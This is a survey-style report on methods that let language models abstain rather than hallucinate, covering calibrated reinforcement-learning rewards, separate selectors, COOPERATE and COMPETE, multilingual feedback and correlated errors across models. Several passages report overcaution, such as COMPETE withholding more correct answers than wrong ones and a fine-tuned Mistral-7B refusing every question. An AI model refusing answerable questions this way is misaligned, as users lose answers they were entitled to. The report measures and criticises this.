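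Another option is to let the user set the threshold for abstaining. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* trains a model to estimate its chance *p* of being right and to abstain when the estimate falls below that threshold, *t*. Pan, Zhao and colleagues describe the reward for abstaining as 2*t* − 1, so answering has the higher expected reward exactly when *p* > *t*.

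Abstain-R1, another method from 2026, also rewards the model for saying what information a question is missing, such as the dog's weight in the earlier question about prednisone. This should also discourage blanket refusal, because "I don't know" alone can't earn the reward. The reward helps less when the question is complete but the model lacks the fact needed to answer it.

Che and colleagues remove abstention from training altogether. Their model must always answer and also give a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. With *Y* = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

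*αY* + 1 − (*Y* − *c*)².

The squared term is smallest on average when *c* equals the true chance of being right. Used alone, it would favor a model that is always wrong and reports 0, which would score 1, over one that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3, which would score 0.79 on average. Any *α* above 1 makes being right score higher. In use, a program shows the answer only if *c* exceeds the chosen threshold.

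This resembles the padding form of R-Tuning. On the mixture that had made Qwen2.5-1.5B collapse, coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The confidence came from a small component that reads the model's internal state, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could state it equally well in words.

### Training a separate selector

If confidence can come from a separate component, developers may not need to retrain the answering model at all. Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches in October 2026, using Qwen3-14B and short factual questions without documents. They built their selector as follows:

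1. The original model gives four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions.
2. A copy of the model with a small set of added weights learns to predict whether an answer matches the reference, from the question and the answer alone.
3. A simple formula, fitted on 500 other questions, turns its score into a probability.
4. In use, the original model answers, and the system shows the answer only if this probability exceeds the threshold *t*.

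The baseline was a confidence filter, which prompts the original model to assess whether its own answer is true and converts the result into a probability in the same way.

The reinforcement learning experiments covered four variants, all with the paper's scoring rule as the reward. One variant compared responses in groups of four, and the others in groups of eight. For two variants, each question appeared with a single threshold in the prompt, and for the other two, it appeared with three different thresholds. The last variant always used *t* = 0.75 in the reward, regardless of the threshold in the prompt. Each variant had three training runs.

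The table averages results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which were not used in training. The score is the average number of points per question under the same rule. The reinforcement-learning row shows the variant with the highest score.

| | TriviaQA: coverage | selective risk | score | NQ-Open: coverage | selective risk | score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
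| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Confidence filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | undefined | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors on those it answered. The extra coverage came almost entirely from the stricter threshold, where the filter answered two of 2,000 questions and the selector answered 21%. At a threshold of 0.65, both answered about 40% of the questions, but the selector was wrong on 16% of those it answered and the filter on 23%.

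Terven and colleagues also fitted the filter's formula to the selector's training labels, but this brought no improvement. The selector must therefore have learned to use information in the questions and answers that the model's own verdict does not reflect.

The comparisons between the reinforcement-learning variants were inconclusive. Larger groups, several thresholds per question and a reward that follows the requested threshold each raised the average score, but the 99% interval for each difference included zero. For the last change, the differences in the three runs were +0.051, +0.075 and −0.019.

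On NQ-Open, the selector still scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. At a threshold of 0.65, 46% of the answers it released were wrong, and answering scores better than abstaining only when fewer than 35% are wrong. Its probabilities came from a formula fitted on TriviaQA and were evidently too high for these questions.

Some of the apparent errors were correct answers that the exact-match marking had rejected. A reviewer checked a sample of 62 responses marked wrong, drawn from both datasets, and judged 40 of them right. The sample was not random, so it doesn't give the overall rate of marking errors. Correcting the marks on the reviewed answers raised the selector's NQ-Open score to −0.004, which is still no evidence that the selector beats abstaining.

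These results don't refute TruthRL. The rise in coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% is an improvement over a filter on the untrained model, and Terven and colleagues planned no direct test of the selector against reinforcement learning. All four variants also did far better than the original model on TriviaQA, scoring between −0.027 and +0.009 compared with −0.141, but it remains unclear which variant is best. In an earlier experiment with the same model, Terven and colleagues compared a reward like TruthRL's with an ordinary reward for correct answers. Training with the TruthRL-style reward gave a score 0.167 higher on TriviaQA, which agrees with TruthRL's main result.

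The training also differed in ways that probably matter. Each run used only 504 questions, without documents or extended reasoning, and marked answers by exact match. Wei and colleagues used a language model to mark answers, and their own training collapsed when they switched to a simple rule.

The thresholds were stricter too. The TruthRL version of Llama-3.1-8B was right on 74% of the CRAG questions it answered, which meets a threshold of 0.65 but not 0.85. By Terven and colleagues' standard, it would score about +0.07 at the first threshold and −0.08 at the second.

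Training the selector took about 40 minutes per run, compared with two hours for reinforcement learning, but the selector has to score every answer once in use. The approaches could also be combined by having a selector check the answers of a model that has already learned to abstain, though Terven and colleagues tested theirs only on answers from the original model.

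## How do several models decide whether to abstain?

The selector in the previous section learned from trivia questions with reference answers, and its probabilities were too high on questions from another source. Feng and colleagues designed COOPERATE and COMPETE in 2024 partly to avoid this problem. They had adapted eleven existing abstention methods, and most of the stronger ones needed labelled questions for training or for setting a confidence threshold. When they fine-tuned a model to refuse and then switched to a different dataset or model, abstain accuracy fell by as much as 33.8%.

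Methods that need no labels usually have the model check its own answer, but models tend to approve their own false answers. When Feng and colleagues had Mistral-7B judge its own answers to MMLU's exam questions, it approved about half, and 49.8% of those were right. About 50% of all its answers were right, so the check did no better than approving answers at random.

### COOPERATE: reviewers and a judge

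COOPERATE resembles peer review. In its "others" mode, the reviewers are different models:

1. A model answers the question.
2. Three other models each receive the question and the answer, and write feedback on whether the answer is correct.
3. The first model receives the question, its answer and the three reviews, and chooses between "True" and "False". If it chooses "False", the system abstains.

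In "self" mode, one model plays every part. After answering, it writes three background passages about the question, as a specialist in factual information, then in common sense, then in mathematics. It then reviews its answer three times, each time with a different passage in the prompt, and finally acts as judge. The specialisms are the same for every question, so a question about a film also gets a mathematical passage.

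In one published example, a model was asked who kills Tony at the end of the film *West Side Story* and correctly answered "Chino". One reviewer agreed, but two others named Bernardo, and the judge rejected the answer. Feng and colleagues present this as an example of a judge merging conflicting reviews, but it is also an over-refusal.

On MMLU, the judge sided with the majority of the reviewers 84.2% of the time, so COOPERATE usually gives the same result as a majority vote. Feng and colleagues read ten of the cases where the judge sided with the minority and found that in eight of them the minority review contained new information.

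### COMPETE: arguments for rival answers

COMPETE never asks whether the answer is right. Instead, it tests whether the model keeps its answer after reading text in favour of another one:

1. A model answers the question.
2. The procedure picks a rival answer. For a multiple-choice question, this is one of the other options at random. For an open question, a model proposes one.
3. Another model writes a passage of supposed knowledge about the rival answer.
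4. The first model answers the question again with this passage in the prompt. The instructions allow it to ignore irrelevant or wrong information.
5. The procedure repeats this for three rival answers. If the model's answer changes in most of the three attempts, the system abstains.

The idea is that a model with firm knowledge will ignore a misleading passage, while a model that guessed will follow it.

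Feng and colleagues don't show COMPETE on the *West Side Story* question, but the rival answers would be Riff, Bernardo and "he kills himself". If only the passage about Bernardo changed the model's answer, that would be one change in three, and the user would see "Chino".

The same rule can also keep a wrong answer. Suppose the model had first answered "Bernardo", and only the passage about Chino changed its answer. That is again one change in three, so the user would see "Bernardo", even though the model switched to the right answer as soon as it read an argument for it. COMPETE therefore measures how easily any contrary text changes an answer, rather than how well the evidence supports it.

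Feng and colleagues tested both procedures on one accounting question. A company pays $6,000 on 1 July for utilities used in the month to 15 June, and $8,000 on 1 August for the following month. How much does it owe on 30 June? The correct answer is $10,000, all of the first bill and half of the second. The model answered $7,000. In COOPERATE, the judge rejected this answer in both modes. In COMPETE, the model changed its answer after reading a passage in favour of $6,000. None of the published reviews or passages contains the right answer, so reviewers can help to catch an error even when they can't correct it.

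In another example, the model answered that a day on the Moon lasts 24 hours. The right option was 29 Earth days, but the model kept its answer after reading a passage that argued for 18 years. COMPETE can catch an error only if the model changes its answer after reading a conflicting passage, so it should have trouble catching the confident errors that Cheang and colleagues call associated hallucinations.

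### The original results

Feng and colleagues tested three models: Mistral-7B, Llama 2 70B and ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5). All three are now far behind current models. The questions came from four datasets:

- MMLU, with 1,000 test questions;
- Knowledge Crosswords, whose 1,007 questions each require several linked facts;
- HellaSwag, with 1,000 questions about how an everyday situation continues;
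- Propaganda, with 200 questions about which propaganda technique a news article uses.

Three of the eleven baselines used confidence scores, three used training, three used prompts and two used agreement between answers. One of the trained baselines was a form of refusal-aware fine-tuning with replaced answers.

COMPETE had the highest reliable accuracy in six of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and COOPERATE had the highest in three. Feng and colleagues received an Outstanding Paper Award for this work at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language processing.

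The largest reported improvement in abstain accuracy over the strongest baseline is 19.3% in relative terms. This matches the result for Llama 2 on HellaSwag, where abstain accuracy rose by 11.4 percentage points, from 59.0% to 70.4%. On this measure, one of the two procedures led in 6 of the 12 combinations.

### How many questions did each method answer?

A system can raise its reliable accuracy by answering very little. Feng and colleagues don't publish coverage, but it follows from two measures that they do publish. Let *c* be the coverage and *r* the reliable accuracy. Right answers then make up *c* × *r* of all questions and wrong answers *c* × (1 − *r*). Effective reliability is the first minus the second:

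effective reliability = *c* × *r* − *c* × (1 − *r*) = *c* × (2*r* − 1),

so

coverage = effective reliability ÷ (2 × reliable accuracy − 1).

For COMPETE with ChatGPT on MMLU, this gives 0.306 ÷ (2 × 0.947 − 1) ≈ 0.34. The table applies the formula to five methods. The self-consistency threshold is the sample-and-agree method mentioned earlier, run with five samples.

| ChatGPT on MMLU | Reliable accuracy | Effective reliability | Coverage | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions |
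|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency threshold | 76.6% | 0.424 | 80% | 61 | 19 |
| Fine-tuned to refuse | 84.0% | 0.422 | 62% | 52 | 10 |
| COOPERATE, self | 84.1% | 0.436 | 64% | 54 | 10 |
| COOPERATE, others | 78.0% | 0.362 | 65% | 50 | 14 |
| COMPETE | 94.7% | 0.306 | 34% | 32 | 2 |

The published abstain F1 for the first two methods is slightly inconsistent with the other figures, so their coverage may be a few points higher than shown.

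ChatGPT got about 70 of every 100 questions right when it answered them all. COMPETE therefore withheld about 38 correct answers and 28 wrong ones, so more than half of its abstentions were over-refusals.

COMPETE's other wins with ChatGPT came at even lower coverage. It reached a reliable accuracy of 93.9% on HellaSwag while answering about 20% of the questions, and 87.5% on Knowledge Crosswords while answering fewer than 5%, although ChatGPT could get about 60% of the Knowledge Crosswords questions right. Low coverage also helped one of the baselines, a method based on the model's stated confidence. With Llama 2 on HellaSwag, it beat both procedures with a reliable accuracy of 94.4%, but it answered fewer than 4% of the questions.

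The results therefore show that COMPETE is more cautious than the baselines, but not that it is better at choosing which questions to refuse. Feng and colleagues set the baselines' thresholds to minimise errors and over-refusals together, but compared the methods mainly on a measure that does not count over-refusals. A fairer test would be to tighten the self-consistency threshold until that baseline, like COMPETE, answered about 34% of the questions, and then compare error rates.

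Which of these three methods scores highest on these MMLU questions depends on the user's answer threshold. The self-consistency threshold scores highest when the answer threshold is below about 0.46, COOPERATE in self mode from there to about 0.72, and COMPETE above that.

On effective reliability, where each error cancels one correct answer, COOPERATE leads in seven of the 12 combinations and COMPETE leads in none. COOPERATE's clearest lead is with Llama 2 on HellaSwag, where its "others" mode answered about 60% of the questions and got 70.0% of those right. The self-consistency threshold answered about half as many and got 66.7% of those right.

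Another of the seven wins is doubtful. With ChatGPT on Propaganda, the published figures imply that COOPERATE passed on correct answers to 44% of the questions. But the figures for the other methods imply that ChatGPT got about 40% right at most when it answered every question. COOPERATE can only pass on or withhold ChatGPT's answers, so it can't increase the share of questions answered correctly.

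In three of the combinations, every method had negative effective reliability, so a system that refused every question would have scored higher. Two were on Propaganda and one on Knowledge Crosswords, and all three involved one of the two weaker models.

The table also lets us directly compare the two families of methods in this report. On MMLU, COOPERATE in self mode and the fine-tuned ChatGPT gave almost the same numbers of right and wrong answers, though COOPERATE used no labelled questions. On Knowledge Crosswords and HellaSwag, the fine-tuned model had clearly higher effective reliability than the better mode of COOPERATE (0.310 compared with 0.175, and 0.429 compared with 0.350, respectively). However, the fine-tuned model had trained on questions from the same dataset each time, and developers often don't have such questions. The same kind of training made Mistral-7B refuse every question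 on Knowledge Crosswords.

Some of the results also depend on the wording of the prompts. Feng and colleagues tried three paraphrases of each procedure's prompts with Mistral-7B on MMLU, and all six did worse than the original prompts. COMPETE's reliable accuracy fell from 73.5% to between 65.5% and 69.8%, below the fine-tuned baseline's 70.9%. Feng and colleagues still describe the procedures as relatively robust.

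### Questions that nobody should answer

Feng and colleagues also tested the methods on two of their question sets where they count only abstention as correct. One set contains ambiguous questions, and the other contains questions about the 2023 elections that ChatGPT wrote from Wikipedia summaries. COMPETE abstained most often on average across the three models and both sets.

This is expected, given its low coverage elsewhere. Neither set includes questions that the models should answer, so the test can't distinguish a model that recognises ambiguous questions from one that abstains on most questions of any kind.

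Mistral-7B tended to abstain less often on questions about elections in Africa or Asia, so it invented more of the results there. Feng and colleagues see this as a fairness problem, because people asking about those regions would receive more false answers. The test had only 200 questions across all continents, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Abstaining, searching and deciding again

An abstention can also trigger a search for the missing information. Feng and colleagues built this procedure around COMPETE:

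1. The model answers from its own knowledge, and COMPETE decides whether to accept the answer.
2. If COMPETE rejects it, the system searches Wikipedia and adds what it finds to the prompt.
3. The model answers again, and COMPETE makes a second decision.
4. If COMPETE rejects the new answer too, the system abstains, on the assumption that the search found nothing useful.

The procedure reduced the share of wrong answers by 21.2% to 56.6%, compared with giving the model no documents or giving it documents for every question. These figures don't show how many correct answers the system withheld.

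The second decision matters because documents don't always help. When Mistral-7B received a retrieved document with every MMLU question, the effective reliability of COMPETE fell from 0.140 to 0.128, while that of the method based on stated confidence fell from 0.141 to 0.027.

Searching only after COMPETE abstains saves little work because COMPETE abstains so often. With Mistral-7B on MMLU, it accepted only about 30% of the answers, so the system would need to search and run COMPETE again for about 70% of the questions.

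### Finding the step that failed

Some questions require several facts in sequence, and a model may lack only one. Feng and colleagues applied each abstention method separately to every step of the three-step Knowledge Crosswords questions. With ChatGPT, COOPERATE and COMPETE had error rates 67.2% to 81.2% lower than the strongest baselines, though a caption in the same paper gives the reduction as at least 82%.

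For each question, they also compared the number of steps at which COMPETE abstained with the number that the model got wrong. The two numbers matched for 73.4% of the questions. Based on the published counts, they would match for about 39% if abstentions and errors were unrelated, so COMPETE's abstentions were clearly related to how much the model knew.

But this doesn't show that COMPETE abstained at the right steps. If the model fails at the first step and COMPETE abstains only at the third, both counts are one and the question counts as a match. A system that used the abstention to decide which missing fact to search for would then search for the wrong one.

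### Feedback in related languages

Models often know less in low-resource languages, which have little text in their training data, and abstention methods also work less well in these languages. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that a method based on a model's stated confidence barely worked with Aya-13B, a multilingual model. In low-resource languages, Aya gave the same confidence, such as 0.8, for nearly every question.

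Their remedy is a variant of COOPERATE in which one model reviews its own answer in several languages:

1. The model answers a question in, say, Bengali.
2. It writes a paragraph of feedback on the answer in each of three related languages.
3. It reads all the feedback and decides whether the answer is true or false. If false, it abstains.

Feng and colleagues hope that text in different languages gives the model access to different knowledge, so the reviews will repeat one another less. To choose the languages, they use a database that describes each language by six kinds of feature, including grammar, sounds, ancestry and location, and average the differences. For Bengali, this selects Hindi, Telugu and Nepali. It works less well for other languages, such as Chinese, for which it selects Arabic, Slovak and Danish.

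They tested the method on machine translations of MMLU and HellaSwag. The table shows GPT-4's average abstain accuracy on MMLU in eight high-resource languages, such as German and Chinese, and seven low-resource ones, all from South Asia:

| | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the question and decide in English | 76.4% | 62.1% |
| Feedback in the question's own language | 72.8% | 61.3% |
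| Feedback in English | 78.9% | 61.7% |
| Feedback in random languages | 69.8% | 63.1% |
| Feedback in related languages | 78.5% | 67.8% |

For low-resource languages, feedback in related languages beat the strongest baseline, which decides in English whether to abstain, by 5.7 points. Feng and colleagues report this as a relative improvement of "up to 9.2%". The average relative gain across two models and two datasets was 4.9%. In high-resource languages, feedback in English did just as well.

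The comparison with random languages and a further experiment with ChatGPT on low-resource languages both suggest that the choice of language matters. In the ChatGPT experiment, abstain accuracy was 41.8% with the most distant languages, 44.3% with the usual related ones and 53.2% with languages from the same cultural group. Cultural grouping had the best result of nine ways of defining relatedness, so some of its advantage may be luck.

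Feng and colleagues also had GPT-4 classify how the three pieces of feedback related to one another. Feedback in related languages conflicted more often, and abstention decisions were most accurate when the feedback conflicted. Conflicting feedback therefore seems to help the judge more than repetitive feedback does.

Having Aya-13B write the feedback on GPT-4's answers raised abstain accuracy in the low-resource languages further, from 67.8% to 71.5%, with gains in six of the seven, but lowered it in high-resource languages. A much smaller model can evidently be a useful reviewer in languages where it has been trained better than the model it reviews.

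These are gains in abstain accuracy, which can be fairly high even when most of the answers given are wrong. In low-resource languages, Aya-13B with related-language feedback had an abstain accuracy of 63.5% on MMLU, but only 44.7% of the answers it gave were right. Its effective reliability was −0.03, so users who weigh an error and a correct answer equally would have been slightly better off with a system that always refused.

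Feedback can also be wrong, and then it may turn a good decision into a bad one. Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *CausalAbstain*, therefore add a test of whether to use it. The model first judges its answer three times without feedback. It then writes three pieces of feedback in each language and makes a decision after each one. Two comparisons follow, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence again as the measure of distance:

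- the direct effect is the distance between the decisions without feedback and a coin toss;
- the indirect effect is the distance between the decisions with feedback and those without it.

If the direct effect is at least as large as the indirect effect in every language, the system uses the majority decision from those made without feedback. Otherwise it uses the majority decision from all those made with feedback. The rule uses feedback when the feedback changes the decisions a lot and the model was undecided without it. The rule doesn't test whether the feedback is true, and a persuasive false review could also change the decisions a lot.

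With GPT-4o, this raised average abstain accuracy over eight languages from 72.5% to 73.8% on MMLU and from 73.0% to 75.4% on HellaSwag, compared with ordinary related-language feedback. In Sun and colleagues' tests with ChatGPT and Aya-13B, most of the benefit usually came from the feedback itself. Always using the feedback was 1.4 to 6.3 points better than never using it, and choosing when to use it added another 0.6 to 2.3 points.

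### What collaboration costs

Every review, passage and decision requires another call to a model. The table counts the calls for one multiple-choice question, based on the published prompts and default settings:

| | Calls to the answering model | Calls to other models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 1 | 0 |
| Answer, then self-check | 2 | 0 |
| Self-consistency threshold | 6 | 0 |
| COOPERATE, self | 8 | 0 |
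| COOPERATE, others | 2 | 3 |
| COMPETE | 4 | 3 |
| Related-language feedback | 5 | 0 |
| CausalAbstain, three languages | 22 | 0 |

Feng and colleagues list only two calls to the answering model for COMPETE. Two calls are enough for one rival answer, but three rival answers require four, one at the start and one after each passage.

The paper's argument that a few small models can check a very large one with little compute works well for the others mode of COOPERATE, where the small models write the reviews and the large model only answers and judges. It is weaker for COMPETE, because the large model has to answer four times, although each answer can be as short as one letter. It doesn't apply to the self mode of COOPERATE, where the large model writes every passage and review itself.

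A system can generate the three reviews in COOPERATE at the same time, because they don't depend on one another. In the others mode, instead of waiting for every call in turn, the user then waits for three steps: the answer, the slowest review and the decision.

More model calls don't guarantee better decisions about whether to abstain. In *Answering the Wrong Question*, Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026) describe a method that prompts one model three times. They report that it costs less than COOPERATE or COMPETE and had higher abstain accuracy in most of their tests on newer models.

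## When does a second model's opinion help?

A second model can expose an error only if it doesn't make the same one. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a system shows the first model's answer only when the second model gives the same answer. The outcome depends on how their errors overlap:

| | Never wrong on the same question | Unrelated errors | Identical errors |
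|---|---|---|---|
| Answered, right | 60 | 64 | 80 |
| Answered, wrong | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Abstained, would have been right | 20 | 16 | 0 |
| Abstained, would have been wrong | 20 | 18 | 0 |

(With unrelated errors, both models are wrong on 4 questions, and the table assumes that they give the same wrong answer to 2 of them.)

Abstaining when the models disagree also withholds some correct answers, because sometimes only the second model is wrong. When two models give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at most one is right. If they are equally accurate overall, each is right on the same number of disputed questions, so the first model is right on at most half of them. Abstaining on every disagreement therefore scores at least as well as answering if the answer threshold is 0.5 or higher. If the second model is weaker, more of the withheld answers would have been right.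 If it is stronger, showing its answer may be better.

A second model is useful mainly because it can catch errors that repeated sampling misses. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, repeated sampling makes it look certain. Such errors probably often come from misleading associations in the training text, which a model trained differently may not have learned.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

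Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, measure disagreement by comparing what the answers mean. A separate program scores the similarity of two answers, with 1 for the same meaning. For each question, they compute

own uncertainty = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers,

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and those of other models.

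The difference between the total uncertainty and the model's own uncertainty is the part that comes from disagreement with other models. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, its own uncertainty is 0. If the other models' answers have an average similarity of 0.3 to that answer, the total uncertainty is 0.7, all of it from disagreement. If the other models give the same wrong answer too, the total is 0 and the error goes undetected.

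Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, on ten tasks that included trivia, maths, translation and summarising. They compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of the five, so both methods used the same number of samples. Total uncertainty, which uses answers from all five models, separated right answers from wrong ones better than repeated sampling did on every task, averaged over the models. The largest gain in AUROC (0.5 is guessing) was 0.15, on HotpotQA. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Disagreement between models was most informative when a model's own answers were most consistent, the cases in which repeated sampling fails.

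The gains are smaller when a system withholds only a few answers. When it withheld the most uncertain 20%, accuracy on the remaining HotpotQA questions was 69.2% with total uncertainty and 66.2% with the model's own uncertainty. That was the largest gain on any of the ten tasks, and accuracy fell on two. When it withheld 10%, total uncertainty was better on four tasks and worse on four. A measure that averages over all levels of coverage improved on all ten, so most of the benefit must come when the system abstains often.

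Surprisingly, disagreement was a better signal of errors on tasks where the models tended to succeed on the same questions. On these tasks, the models give similar answers when they are right and different answers when they are wrong. In summarising, however, two good summaries can differ, so disagreement between models is weak evidence of an error.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use a cheaper method in which the second model doesn't write anything. It processes the question and the first model's answer, and a program records the probability it gives to each token of that answer. The score is

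cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ log *p*ᵢ),

where *T* is the number of tokens in the answer and *p*ᵢ is the second model's probability for token *i*. For a one-token answer, a probability of 0.5 gives a score of 2 and a probability of 0.01 gives 100. When Llama-3-8B answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, Qwen2.5-7B gave that year a low probability, so the score was high. (The right year is 1941.) A related score, cross-model entropy, measures how uncertain the second model is at each position, whichever token the first model chose.

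The experiments used seven models, from 270 million to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU's exam questions, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. On TriviaQA without a supporting passage, the first model's entropy did better, at 0.78 compared with 0.75. Of these tests, answering trivia from memory is the closest to the missing-fact problem.

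Gorbett and Jana also compared other ways to use a second model. The table gives average AUROCs for pairs in which the second model was more than five points more accurate:

| | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the second model if the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
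| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Compare ten answers from the first model | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Have the second model answer, then compare | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Asking the second model for a verdict on the first model's answer was barely better than guessing on three of the four tests. COOPERATE uses a similar method, although its reviewers write feedback before the judge decides. Having the second model answer the question itself worked much better, but generating an answer takes more computation than processing an existing one.

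In every pair, the second model was at least as accurate as the first, so using its answers would often have been the simplest improvement. When the two were almost equally accurate, cross-model perplexity could do worse than guessing. With Qwen2.5-7B checking Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, it had an AUROC of 0.42, while Mistral's own entropy reached 0.85. On MMLU, however, the size of the accuracy gap made no clear difference.

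### Models often make the same mistakes

These methods depend on models making different errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. For 71 models on four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they picked wrong options at random. For 349 models on questions with up to ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

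Kim and colleagues then estimated how much features of a pair of models add to this agreement. On the four-option questions, coming from the same company added about 2 points, and both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 13.5. On the other set, the same company added about 7 points, the same base architecture about 8, and the same increase in accuracy about 5.

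A vision model that Meta built on one of its language models has learned much of the same material, so the two can make the same mistakes. Two Llama models related in this way chose the same option on 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

The effect of accuracy is harder to explain. The questions that strong models still miss may have an especially plausible wrong option. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, because two strong models that both choose the right option would count as agreeing on a wrong one. The study does not separate these explanations.

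A more recent test shows the same problem with current models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3% right, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

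At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group "knows" the answer but that voting can't recover it. The figure is weak evidence for this, because 15 people choosing at random among four options would include a right answer on

1 − 0.75¹⁵ ≈ 98.7%

of questions.

Combining models may still be useful. The average model got about 75% right, and the vote beat 11 of the 15. A developer without labelled questions wouldn't know to choose Gemini. A majority vote answers every question, so this comparison doesn't test whether a system should abstain when the models disagree.

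### How many votes is a panel worth?

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measures the harm from shared errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people.

For each pair of models, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated. The average was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

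effective votes = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *n* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation. It comes from the variance of an average. If each vote has variance *v*, the average of *n* votes has variance

(*v*/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

and the formula gives the number of unrelated votes whose average would vary by the same amount. For Kohli's panel it gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18. The table shows the result for other panels:

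| Average correlation of errors | 3 models | 5 models | 9 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

At the correlation Kohli measured, three models provide 1.7 effective votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above 2.6.

The panel got 72.0% of the items right, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two similar tasks, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But identifying the best member requires labelled data, as with the Colombian questions.

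Choosing models from different companies helped little. The average correlation was 0.39 between models from different families and 0.44 between models from the same family. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Prompting the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Many of the items are ambiguous, which could make models appear to share errors on items where people also disagree. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. Models' errors might be more or less similar when they recall facts than when they judge sentences, so the two-vote figure shouldn't be applied directly to factual questions.

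The panel's agreement was still informative. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with 36.9% of the majority answers on the other 681 items. If the models' errors had been unrelated, only about 0.02% of the unanimous answers would have been wrong.

A system that answered only when all nine models agreed would give 290 right answers and 29 wrong ones, compared with 720 and 280 for a vote on every item. The vote would have been right on 63% of the items the system withheld, so this rule beats the vote only for users whose answer threshold is above 0.63. For users whose threshold is above 0.91, even the unanimous answers aren't reliable enough. A fair test of the panel would compare this rule with one good model that uses its own confidence to choose which items to answer, at the same coverage.

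### What agreement hides

Lower correlation doesn't guarantee fewer shared errors, because a model's own error rate matters too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined this with claims that models had to judge true or false. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share of false claims that both accept is

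*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the overlap that would occur if the errors were unrelated, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. For example, if each model accepts 20% of false claims and *ρ* is 0.36, both models accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Lowering *ρ* to 0.26 reduces the overlap to 8.2%. Keeping *ρ* at 0.36 but lowering each error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

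Experiments on 15 open models and five datasets are consistent with this. Gorbett and colleagues compared the models' written verdicts with those of probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

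Using probes instead of written verdicts reduced shared errors from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims, after adjusting for how often each method accepts a claim. Almost all of this reduction came from the probes' greater accuracy, because their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written verdicts. Disagreement between two probes exposed only about two fifths of the more accurate probe's errors.

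Comparing two models can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The check finds those 6 shared errors but misses the 4 in which both models accept only the false claim.

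This check gives a minimum for how often two models are wrong when they agree. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models in the median pair accepted in writing were false. The check alone could prove a rate of only 2% to 11%. It is least useful for models that rarely contradict themselves, even if they are often wrong.

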